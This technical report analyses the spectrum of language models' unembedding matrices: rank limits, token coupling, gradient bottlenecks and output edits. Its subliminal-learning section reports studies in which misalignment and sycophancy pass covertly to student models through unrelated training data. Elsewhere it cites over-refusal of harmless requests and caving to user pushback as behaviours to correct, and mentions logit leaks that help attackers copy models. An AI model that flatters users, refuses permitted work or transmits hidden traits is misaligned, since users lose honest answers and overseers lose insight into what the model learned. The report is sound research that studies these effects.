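# What the spectrum of a language model's unembedding matrix reveals about controllable behavior

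## From hidden state to next token

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. To write a sentence, a program runs the model on the text so far, picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The last set of weights used in each run is the unembedding matrix, which converts the model's internal vector of numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Its name is lm_head in code libraries and the output embedding or the readout in some papers.

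This step is a single matrix multiplication, so the weights alone determine how moving the internal vector in any direction changes each token's score. The singular value decomposition ranks directions by how strongly they affect these scores, and researchers use this ranking to inspect trained models and change their output. Analyzing this step can't fully explain a model's behavior, because most of the model's computation happens earlier.

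### The last steps of the computation

At each layer, a model holds a hidden state, a vector of d numbers, for every token position in the text. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, gives typical ranges of 768 to 8,192 for the width d and 30,000 to 130,000 for the vocabulary size V. Several recent vocabularies are larger. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, lists 201,088 tokens and a width of 2,880 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 256,000 tokens and a width of 2,304 for Google's Gemma-2-2B. The unembedding matrix W has one row of d numbers per vocabulary token. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined ten base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, whose W has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 525 million weights.

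The model applies a final normalization to the last layer's output vector before multiplying it by W. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. The Pythia models, an open research series, use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. Both methods then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, γ, and LayerNorm also adds a learned constant to each.

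Normalization discards the vector's length. Making the last layer's output longer therefore changes almost nothing, and its direction determines the prediction. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the resulting geometry. The normalized vectors all lie on a sphere, which the learned weights and W stretch into an ellipsoid. Every set of scores that a model can produce lies on this ellipsoid, which differs from model to model.

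Usage of the term "final hidden state" varies. Xu gives the name to the vector before normalization. Finlayson and colleagues give it to the vector after normalization, as do He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, and theirs is the more convenient usage, because that vector, h, is the one that W multiplies:

z = Wh

Each entry of z is a logit, the score of one token, and equals the dot product of that token's row with h. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

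pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If one token's logit is 0.2 higher than another's, it is 1.22 times as likely, and if it is 4 higher, it is about 55 times as likely.

A separate decoding step chooses the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after dividing all logits by a temperature. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. The same change to the logits can have quite different effects under the two rules. If it moves the top token's logit from just above the runner-up's to just below it, greedy decoding switches to the runner-up every time in that context, while sampling frequencies shift by only a percentage point or two.

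### Directions, patterns and gains

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ aᵢ vᵢᵀ

Here vᵢ is a singular direction, a vector of length one in the space of hidden states. The vector aᵢ also has length one but has an entry for every token, and it gives the pattern in which the logits change when h moves along vᵢ. The singular value σᵢ is the gain, meaning the size of that change per unit moved. The logits are the sum of the vectors aᵢ, each multiplied by σᵢ and by the dot product of h with vᵢ. The singular directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the patterns. The spectrum is the list of singular values from largest to smallest.

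The square of the i-th singular value equals the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the squared dot products between each token's row and vᵢ. Xu points out that this sum counts every token equally, no matter how rarely it occurs. A small singular value therefore indicates that the vocabulary as a whole varies little along vᵢ, though two particular tokens may still differ along it.

Xu gives the unfinished sentence "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both plausible next tokens. A toy model with four tokens and two-dimensional hidden states is enough to work through the example. The table below gives the rows of the model's matrix W, and the current hidden state is h = (1, 0.2).

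| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Probability without the weak direction | Probability without the strong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (2, 0.5) | 2.1 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| glass | (2, −0.5) | 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| zebra | (−2, 0.5) | −1.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| quark | (−2, −0.5) | −2.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The strong direction is v₁ = (1, 0), with a singular value of 4 and the pattern (½, ½, −½, −½). It separates the two sensible continuations from the two absurd ones. The weak direction is v₂ = (0, 1), with a singular value of 1 and the pattern (½, −½, ½, −½), and it separates cup from glass.

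Setting the second number of h to zero removes the weak direction. Each logit moves by 0.1, and cup and glass tie, so greedy decoding no longer favors "cup". Removing the strong direction moves each logit by 2 and leaves all four tokens nearly equal, with zebra exactly as likely as cup. Measured by squared distance between the logits, the second change is 400 times as large as the first. Yet the smaller change is the one that affects the choice between cup and glass, the only choice that was in doubt. Xu found that the smallest singular directions of trained models likewise carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates.

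Papers on this subject use "eigen" and "singular" loosely. W has no eigenvectors, because an eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and W turns d numbers into V numbers. The eigenvectors of the much smaller d by d matrix WᵀW are the singular directions vᵢ, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, here 16 and 1. Xu computes the spectrum from WᵀW. *Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, 2025) describes EigenShift, its method for reducing toxic text, as an eigen-decomposition of the output layer, and Miyashita writes of eigenvectors, but both compute an SVD of W. The distinction matters when comparing numbers, since a ratio of 4 between singular values is a ratio of 16 between eigenvalues.

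The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, because reversing both vᵢ and aᵢ leaves their product unchanged. One program may return (½, ½, −½, −½) as the strong pattern and another (−½, −½, ½, ½). Miyashita characterizes each direction by the twenty tokens with the highest entries in aᵢ, so reversing the sign would replace them with the twenty tokens that had the lowest entries. In the toy model, the top tokens would be zebra and quark instead of cup and glass.

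### Three choices that change the spectrum

Two people can decompose the same model's unembedding matrix W and report different spectra, because other matrices produce the same predictions.

One source of disagreement is the learned weight γ in the final normalization. If u is the normalized vector before γ multiplies it, then Wh = W diag(γ) u, apart from a fixed offset in models that add a constant. An analyst can leave γ in the hidden state and decompose the stored W, or fold γ into the matrix and decompose W diag(γ). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the algebra. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) splits LayerNorm into a fixed linear map, which can be folded into the matrix, and division by the standard deviation, which can't because it varies with the input. Xu still gets a fixed matrix by holding the divisor at its original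 value when changing the state, then checks the results with the divisor recomputed.

Folding does not change the logits, but it can change the order of the singular directions. If the toy model had γ = (1, 8), its folded matrix would have singular values of 8 and 4, and the direction that separates cup from glass would come first. The folded matrix gives a more defensible ranking of directions, because u lies on a sphere and h generally does not. Miyashita decomposes the stored matrix and uses that sphere to justify interpreting its directions. This argument fits the folded matrix better, because γ deforms the sphere before W acts. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes one direction of the state, so Xu counts 2,047 singular directions in Pythia-1B rather than 2,048.

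Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. Part of W's effect on the logits is a uniform shift of this kind. Centring W, which means subtracting its average row from every row, removes that shift. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, show that the average logit equals the dot product of h with the average row of W, and that centring leaves all probabilities unchanged. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) states that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is unchanged too.

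The toy matrix is already centred, so we shift it to show the effect. Adding (0, 3) to every row turns cup into (2, 3.5), glass into (2, 2.5), and so on. This changes no probabilities, whatever the hidden state. But the singular values become about 6.1 and 4, and the direction that was weak now has the largest one, even though moving along it mostly raises all four logits together. The rows of trained models also share a common shift, so the largest singular value of an uncentred matrix can largely measure something that doesn't affect predictions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining the output as insensitive to a direction if moving along it does little other than add a constant to all logits.

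Gemma 2 is an exception because it passes each logit through a bounded curve, c·tanh(z/c), before the softmax. A constant added to every logit before the curve no longer cancels exactly in the softmax, so centring only approximately preserves these models' output probabilities.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes folding and centring as standard preprocessing. Xu does both, while Miyashita does neither. TransformerLens, a library for studying model internals, folded and centred the weights by default in version 2.16.1. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), the replacement loader introduced in version 3.0.0 in April 2026 keeps the original weights unless the user requests folding and centring, and version 4.0.0 removed the old loader in September. Spectra computed for the same model in 2025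 and today may therefore differ.

Besides W, a model needs an input embedding matrix, which turns each incoming token into a vector of d numbers. Designers can use one matrix for both jobs, which is called weight tying, or train two. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) notes that Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, while those of 8 billion and above have separate ones. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports tying in Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 and separate matrices in DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2.

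A tied matrix serves as both the input and the output matrix, but it ends up more like a separate output matrix than a separate input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B, an open model. After fitting the best linear map between each pair of matrices, they measured the cosine similarity of the vectors for the same token, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The tied matrix averaged 0.719 against the separate output matrix and 0.525 against the separate input matrix. The two runs used different versions of the training data, which weakens the comparison a little, but a second pair of models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B, gave the same ordering. The likely cause is that the training signal from the output side is much stronger early in training. Guha found that in untied models the input and output vectors of the same token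 are largely perpendicular, so neither matrix can replace the other. Tying also affects control, because overwriting W in a tied model changes the vectors that enter its first layer as well.

### What counts as controllable behavior

In this report, a controllable behavior is any regularity in a model's output that someone can define, measure and shift by changing logits. The smallest is a choice between two tokens, such as "cup" and "glass", but most behaviors people want to control are patterns over many tokens. Shaik et al. study toxicity, measured in text that models generate from a standard set of prompts. He et al. study refusing harmless requests, calling an external tool for a task the model could do directly, and abandoning a correct answer because the user disputes it.

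Such patterns need measures that cover both kinds of error. For comparison, He and colleagues tested an existing method that rescales selected attention heads. On Llama-3.2-3B, it cut the rate of unneeded tool calls from 100% to 5.8%. But the share of correct decisions about tools also fell, from 63.2% to 41.1%, because the model had stopped making calls that it needed.

W acts on one position at a time, but it influences longer patterns because each generated token becomes input to the next run. A small shift in the odds of an answer's first word, such as between an apology and a direct reply, can redirect everything that follows. This is why He and colleagues apply their correction at the end of the prompt or early in the answer. Their largest model has 14 billion parameters, Xu's has 8 billion, and Shaik and colleagues' has about 7 billion. All are open-weight models, and it is unknown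 how well the results carry over to the much larger commercial systems.

An edit can stop a behavior or fact from appearing in a model's output, which is suppression, without achieving erasure, which also requires that nobody can recover the information from the hidden states. Deleting the weak direction from the toy matrix makes cup and glass equally likely in every context, but this is only suppression. The hidden state is still (1, 0.2), and its second number still shows that it favored cup. In real models, a probe, which is a separately trained predictor, can be used to recover such information. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that existing methods for making models forget tend to achieve suppression without erasure. The logits alone cannot show whether an edit to a few output directions removes a behavior or only keeps it from being decoded.

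## What the rank of the matrix allows and forbids

The unembedding matrix W has far more rows than columns. Every vector of logits is a weighted sum of the d columns, so the logits always lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, whatever the earlier layers compute. In Llama-3.1-8B, d is about 3% of the vocabulary size.

In the toy model from the previous section, the row for quark is the row for cup with both signs reversed, so quark's logit is always minus cup's. Likewise, zebra's logit is always minus glass's. After the softmax, the ratio of cup's probability to glass's therefore always equals the ratio of zebra's to quark's. If a language had a context in which cup was likelier than glass and quark was likelier than zebra, no hidden state could reproduce those probabilities.

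People outside a company can detect the subspace too. Anyone who collects more than d complete logit vectors from a model can compute the rank of the collection, which normally reveals d. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) cites work showing that such leaks occur even when users have only API access, and that they help attackers copy models.

### The softmax bottleneck

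Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, turned this limit into a general statement about language models. Take N contexts and stack their final hidden states as the rows of an N by d matrix H. The logits for all the contexts are then HWᵀ, whose rank is at most d. To get log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts a single number from each row of this matrix, which can raise the rank by at most one:

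rank(log P) ≤ d + 1

The rank of log P, where P is the N by V matrix of the model's probabilities, is at most d + 1. If the matrix of true log-probabilities for a language has a higher rank, the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context, however good its other layers are, a limitation called the softmax bottleneck. In the toy model, d is 2, so the rank of log P is at most 3, but the matrix of true log-probabilities for a language with four tokens can have rank 4.

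The inequality doesn't settle whether real language has such a high rank. Yang and colleagues thought it does, because word choice depends on context in so many subtle ways that a few hundred basic patterns seemed too few to generate it. They had no proof, but they had evidence from a different output layer, the mixture of softmaxes, which averages several softmax distributions computed from different vectors. The logarithm of this average is not a linear function of those vectors, so the rank limit doesn't apply. On Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, the new layer lowered test perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. But these were recurrent networks with about 22 million parameters and hidden states of a few hundred numbers, and a more flexible output layer might also help for reasons unrelated to rank.

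In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested the rank limit separately from the rest of the model. He took about 84,000 strings from the training corpus of the Pythia models and counted which tokens followed each string there. He then fitted logits of rank 2,560, the width of Pythia-2.8B, to these counts. The fit could freely choose the 2,560 numbers in each string's hidden state, without a network having to compute them. It matched the counts far more closely than any trained Pythia model did, including the 12-billion-parameter model, so the rank limit does not explain the trained models' poorer match on these strings.

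Izzo cautions that training involves about 300 billion predictions, and that a low-rank fit may work less well on a larger sample. He adds that the 84,000 strings occur about 254 billion times in the corpus. This repetition makes the counts reliable but doesn't increase the number of different distributions the fit has to match.

Two papers also prove that the bottleneck does not prevent a model from giving the most likely tokens accurate probabilities. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token almost exactly its correct probability, whatever the vocabulary size, provided that W and the hidden states can take any values. For example, if the rows of W are different points on a circle, a hidden state that points toward one of them gives that token the highest logit. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities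 of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the argument to the m most likely tokens, proving that even a random W can produce accurate probabilities for fairly large values of m.

Errors in the probabilities of unlikely tokens don't affect greedy decoding, but sampling sometimes draws one of those tokens. A common remedy is to discard every token below some probability, which fails when a bad token is more probable than a good one. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) shows how to use W to identify tokens whose probabilities the bottleneck may have distorted, regardless of how probable they are.

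### Tokens that can never come first

The geometry of W can prevent greedy decoding from ever choosing a particular token. Suppose that a token's row w is a weighted average of other rows, w = Σᵢ λᵢwᵢ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. Then for every hidden state h,

w·h = Σᵢ λᵢ(wᵢ·h) ≤ maxᵢ(wᵢ·h)

An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, so the token's logit can tie for the highest but never exceed all the others.

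For example, a fifth token in the toy model, "mug", could have the row (2, 0), halfway between the rows for cup and glass. Its logit would then always be halfway between theirs. In the current hidden state it would be 2.0, against 2.1 for cup and 1.9 for glass. Greedy decoding would pick mug only in a tie, but sampling from this hidden state would pick it about a third of the time, so "unreachable" is too strong a word for such tokens. The proof also assumes that the model adds no separate bias to each logit, because a bias could raise mug's logit above the other two. Llama, Pythia and Qwen models have no such biases.

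Such tokens are rare in practice. In 2022, researchers searched 150 public models for them and found none in the 7 language models. They found some in 13 of the 143 machine translation models, but all were noisy, infrequent tokens. A likely reason is that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every point is a corner unless it lies close to the middle, whereas in a plane, a few corner points can enclose thousands of others.

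### Coupling between tokens

A more common effect of the small dimension is that tokens move together. If the hidden state moves a small distance ε along the row of token a, the logit of token b changes by

Δz_b = ε(w_a·w_b)

Moving along w_a leaves a token's logit unchanged only if its row is perpendicular to w_a, and a space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular rows. In the toy model, moving along cup's row until cup's logit rises by 1 also raises the logit of glass by 0.88 and lowers those of zebra by 0.88 and quark by 1.

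It's best to compute these dot products from the centred matrix. Shifting every toy row by (0, 3), as before, would change the dot product of cup and zebra from −3.75 to 8.25, which would wrongly suggest that the two tokens rise together.

How much coupling does the rank force? Rescale every row to length one, so that the dot products become cosines. The squared singular values of the rescaled matrix add up to V, and the sum of all V² squared cosines equals the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. That sum is smallest when all d singular values are equal, which makes it V²/d. After leaving out each token's cosine with itself, the average squared cosine is therefore at least

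(V/d − 1) / (V − 1)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank of the matrix forces a typical cosine of at least about 0.015 between tokens, which is only a little coupling. The coupling is greater than this minimum when the rescaled matrix has an uneven spectrum. Strong coupling between two particular tokens, such as "owl" and "eagle", however, comes from training.

### Entanglement and subliminal learning

Coupling attracted wider interest after *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, a teacher model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them acquired the preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The same process can transmit misalignment.

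*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposed that token entanglement, a coupling between tokens in the unembedding layer, helps explain this. On this account, raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain number tokens, such as "087". The teacher then outputs these numbers more often, and training a student to produce them raises the student's probability of "owl".

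Most of the evidence comes from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. When a prompt told the model that it loved the number 087, "owl" went from a probability of 1% to being one of its five most likely answers when asked for its favorite animal. The same prompt with the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's training data than in the data for other animals. In a separate test on GPT-4.1 nano, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28% when the data was generated without tokens that had a probability below 5%.

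None of these tests isolates W from the model's other layers. Zur and colleagues found the entangled numbers from output probabilities under an owl prompt, and a number in a prompt passes through every layer before it affects the answer. They also acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain the remaining 28%.

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained a Pythia-410M student to match a teacher's output probabilities on random tokens, but left the teacher's preferred token out of the loss. The student's probability for that token still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. Madl then edited the token's row in W to remove everything it shared with its closest neighbors, and the probability fell below 0.001. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. In another test, also leaving the 100 closest neighbors out of the loss reduced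 the probability from 0.49 to 0.03, while leaving out 100 random tokens of similar frequency did not change it. This is good evidence that coupling causes the transfer in his setup. With number sequences, as in the original experiments, the probability reached only 0.017, and Madl does not claim that coupling is the main route of transfer there.

Other traits transfer without it. Madl also trained a Gemma-3-1B teacher to be sycophantic, agreeing with users' claims whether or not they were true. He left words of agreement and correction out of the student's loss, but the student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Leaving out the neighbors of those words reduced this only to 59%. The behavior persisted when he combined the student's earlier layers with the original output matrix, but not when he combined the original earlier layers with the student's output matrix. However, the training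 prompts contained factual claims, so the data was more closely related to the trait than number sequences are to owls.

A smaller hidden width d relative to the vocabulary size V does not produce more transfer either. In the Pythia models, d grows with model size while V barely changes, yet transfer of single-token preferences tended to increase with size up to 6.9 billion parameters. Gemma-3-270M had the smallest ratio of d to V of any model Madl tested, and it showed the least transfer. These results fit the calculation above, in which rank alone forces only slight coupling.

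Whether a trait transfers also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank addition to some of them. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers about its favorite animal mentioned wolves. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, this rose to 50.4% with additions of rank 32 but only 22.0% with rank 256. Training all the weights produced no transfer. W was the same in all the LoRA runs, so its couplings can't explain the difference between them. Nief and colleagues also cite Schrodi and others, who eliminated the effect by excluding from the loss the tokens on which teacher and student would disagree.

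*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that transfer is typically absent when all the weights are free to change, and that explicit penalties can induce it, as low-rank training can. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without low-rank training, by steering the teacher instead of prompting it. Researchers still disagree about which conditions are necessary.

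### The training signal flows back through W

Training uses W in the other direction. For each prediction, the algorithm computes a gradient g with one number per token, which gives the effect of that token's logit on the loss. The final hidden state then receives Wᵀg, which has only d numbers. In terms of the singular value decomposition,

Wᵀg = Σᵢ σᵢ(aᵢ·g)vᵢ

Any part of g that is perpendicular to all d patterns aᵢ disappears at this step. Each remaining component is multiplied by its singular value, so feedback along the directions with the smallest singular values is weak.

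Godey and Artzi call this the gradient bottleneck. They measured it on 10,000 web documents in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. The part of the gradient that is lost is 95–99% as long as the whole. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the surviving part is still about 14–31% as long as the whole, which agrees with the reported cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3. A random subspace of the same dimension would preserve about √(d/V) of the length, or 18% for Llama-3.1-8B, so trained matrices seem to preserve roughly as much of the gradient as a random subspace would.

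To test whether this slows learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. Each had six layers and a width of 4,096, but W was a product of two smaller matrices that limited its rank, with limits ranging from 32 to 4,096 across the models. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss after 700 million tokens, so it learned about 16 times as fast. They also invented a language in which every text repeats a single token. A model with a width of 576 learned it easily when the vocabulary had 1,024 tokens, but with a vocabulary of 131,072, no learning rate they tried worked, even though suitable weights exist.

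In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) accepts the compression but argues that these experiments don't show harm, because lowering the rank of W restricts the model's predictions as well as its feedback. Murugan separated the two effects in a model with 2.26 million parameters. Halving the rank of the feedback alone raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.18 for halving the rank of W. The part of g that never reaches the hidden state is still useful because it updates W. When Murugan removed it from those updates in an even smaller model, the loss rose by 0.63.

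Murugan also has a simpler explanation for the repeated-token result, which is that the model sees too few separate texts. Godey and Artzi count about 300 occurrences of each token at the largest vocabulary size, but these come from only about five separate texts of 64 tokens each. In Murugan's version of the task, a model reached 100% accuracy after seeing 128 one-token texts per symbol, but only 26.6% after seeing the same number of tokens in two 64-token texts.

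His objections undermine the argument from the repeated-token language and show that the 16-fold difference has two causes. But his models are about a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's, so how much the gradient bottleneck harms training in large models is still unknown.

### Side effects of an output edit

Coupling also limits what an output edit can do. If an edit moves the final hidden state only within the span of r chosen directions, as the method of He and colleagues does, the changes to all V logits lie in a subspace of at most r dimensions. With a single direction v, each token's logit changes in proportion to the dot product of its row with v, so a designer can choose v and the step size but cannot set each token's change independently.

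Choosing v perpendicular to a token's row protects that token. But a nonzero v can be perpendicular to at most d − 1 linearly independent rows, which is 4,095 of the 128,256 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. Each additional protected token also leaves fewer directions for producing the intended effect.

Some side effects are harmless in one context and serious in another. Removing the toy model's weak direction ties cup with glass, but it also ties zebra with quark. The zebra and quark tie hardly matters in the sentence about milk, where both words are very unlikely, but it could change the next word in a text about particle physics. Xu shows that, for small changes, each pair of tokens contributes to the change in the prediction in proportion to the product of their probabilities. Testing an edit only on the kind of text it was designed for can therefore miss most of its side effects.

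## Token frequency, anisotropy and rogue dimensions

The singular values of a trained unembedding matrix W are much less even than those of a random matrix. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trained a GPT-2-style model with 125 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. The largest singular value of its unembedding matrix was roughly 300 times the smallest. In a matrix of the same shape filled with independent random numbers, the ratio would be about 1.3.

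Token frequency explains much of this. A few tokens occur constantly and most are rare, and training moves the rows of W for frequent tokens differently from the rows for rare ones. The hidden states that W multiplies also have dominant directions. Some of these directions are single coordinates, and in several models they keep the probability of frequent tokens high.

### How each prediction moves the rows

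The loss for one prediction is −log pₜ, where t is the token that actually came next. Gradient descent changes the row of each token i by

Δwᵢ = η(yᵢ − pᵢ)h

where η is the learning rate and yᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The correct token's row moves toward the hidden state h. Every other row moves away from it, in proportion to the probability that the model had given that token. Suppose the toy model's sentence about milk continues with "glass". The row for glass then moves by 0.56ηh, the row for cup by −0.54ηh, and the rows for zebra and quark by −0.01ηh each.

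A rare token is seldom the correct one, so almost all of its updates are small pushes away from hidden states. To study the effect of these pushes, Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, first consider a token that never occurs in the training text. With all other weights fixed, changing this token's row can reduce the loss only by lowering its logit. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling however far the row moves in that direction. Gao and colleagues prove that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states excludes the origin, which means that all the hidden states lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. They argue that this is nearly certain in models with layer normalization.

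Their argument extends to rare tokens. Two rare words are both absent from almost all contexts, so training pushes their rows in nearly the same way. Under some smoothness and convexity assumptions, each row ends up close to where a never-occurring token's row would be, and therefore close to the other. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, called this the common enemy effect. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supports the emphasis on rare words with an experiment in which freezing their rows during training reduced clustering across the whole vocabulary, including the frequent words.

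The pull on the correct token matters as well. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, average the updates over a dataset of N predictions. In the notation used here, their formula for the rate of change of token t's row is

dwₜ/ds = fₜh̄ₜ − (1/N) Σₙ pₜ(n)hₙ

where s is training time, fₜ is the fraction of predictions in which t is correct, h̄ₜ is the average hidden state in those cases, and pₜ(n) is the probability that the model gives t in case n. Early in training, every token has a probability of about 1/V. The second term is then the same for all tokens, while the first grows with frequency. If the hidden states have a component in common, each row therefore moves along it at a rate roughly proportional to fₜ − 1/V. Frequent tokens move one way and rare tokens the other. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a word like "is", which Gao and colleagues put at about 1% of their data, is 500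 times as frequent as the average token.

This produces a direction that separates frequent tokens from rare ones. Centring W removes the shift that all rows share but keeps this difference, so moving the hidden state along the direction changes the predictions.

Besides frequency, the formula contains h̄ₜ, which is similar for tokens that follow similar contexts, so training gives those tokens similar rows. Yao and Xu trained models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, and found that such co-occurrence statistics matched the strongest similarities between token vectors.

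### The optimizer's part in the drift

The pushes and pulls in the toy example add up to zero, since 0.56 − 0.54 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. This holds for every prediction, because the probabilities and the yᵢ each sum to one. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that the output layer's updates therefore leave the average row unchanged under plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. Individual rows can still move, but the common enemy effect alone can't move the vocabulary as a whole away from the origin.

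Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that, for the weights in a token's row, this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Adam therefore enlarges the updates of rare tokens the most. The rescaled updates no longer cancel across rows, so the average row drifts.

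To test this, they replaced the separate running averages with a single one for the whole vocabulary, a change they call Coupled Adam. In the smaller model, they also tried stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum for the token rows. They trained all other weights with ordinary Adam.

| Model and training data | Optimizer for token rows | Length of the average row, relative to a typical row | Smallest singular value, relative to the largest | Test loss |
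|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M parameters, 20B tokens | Adam | 0.82 | 0.3% | 3.03 |
| 125M parameters, 20B tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 1.7% | 2.97 |
| 125M parameters, 20B tokens | SGD with momentum | 0.02 | 7.4% | 3.00 |
| 2.6B parameters, 210B tokens | Adam | 0.41 | 0.5% | 2.131 |
| 2.6B parameters, 210B tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 1.5% | 2.129 |

The third column also shows how much the drift inflates the spectrum. If all rows are about equally long, squaring the value in that column gives the average row's share of the summed squared singular values. This share is about 67% for the smaller model under Adam, 17% for the larger one, and 0.1% for the smaller one under Coupled Adam. Adding the same vector to every row doesn't change predictions, so much of what an uncentred spectrum measures in the smaller model under Adam has no effect on them.

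This may be why removing most of the drift lowered the larger model's loss by only 0.002. With a quarter of the training data, its loss was slightly higher with Coupled Adam (2.273) than without it (2.257). Each of these large runs was done only once. Similarity measures changed much more. In the smaller model, the correlation between the cosine of two words' vectors and human ratings of their similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57.

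Some unevenness remains without the drift. Even under SGD, the largest singular value was more than 13 times the smallest. The analysis assumes tied input and output matrices but considers only the output layer's gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying causes the small shift that persists under Coupled Adam, but did not test this.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes the drift before looking for structure, by centring and rescaling the rows of W at 32 checkpoints from the training of several Pythia models. The remaining structure changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In the same period, broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, became decodable from the rows. So W acquires information about meaning early, and that information does not depend on the position of the average row.

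### From word frequencies to singular values

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common word has a probability proportional to k^(−α), with α close to 1. In *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, a study of training with 4-bit numbers, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) derive a similar law for singular values. They assume that token frequencies follow Zipf's law with α above 1, and that the token vectors vₖ have length one and are nearly perpendicular, with dot products of order 1/√d.

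The derivation starts from the covariance matrix of the vectors in running text, which counts each token as often as it occurs:

Σ = Σₖ pₖvₖvₖᵀ

If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, each vₖ would be an eigenvector of this matrix, and its eigenvalue would be the word's frequency pₖ. Because they are only nearly perpendicular, the eigenvalues differ from the frequencies by at most an amount of order 1/√d. The vectors of a long text, one column per token, form a second matrix. Its singular values are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, so they fall as k^(−α/2) until they reach a noise floor. With α just above 1, the tenth singular value would be about a third of the first.

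The proof constrains the spectrum less than this suggests. For a width of 4,096, 1/√d is about 0.016, which is larger than the frequency of "is". Unless the true error is much smaller than the bound, the result is informative only for the few most common tokens.

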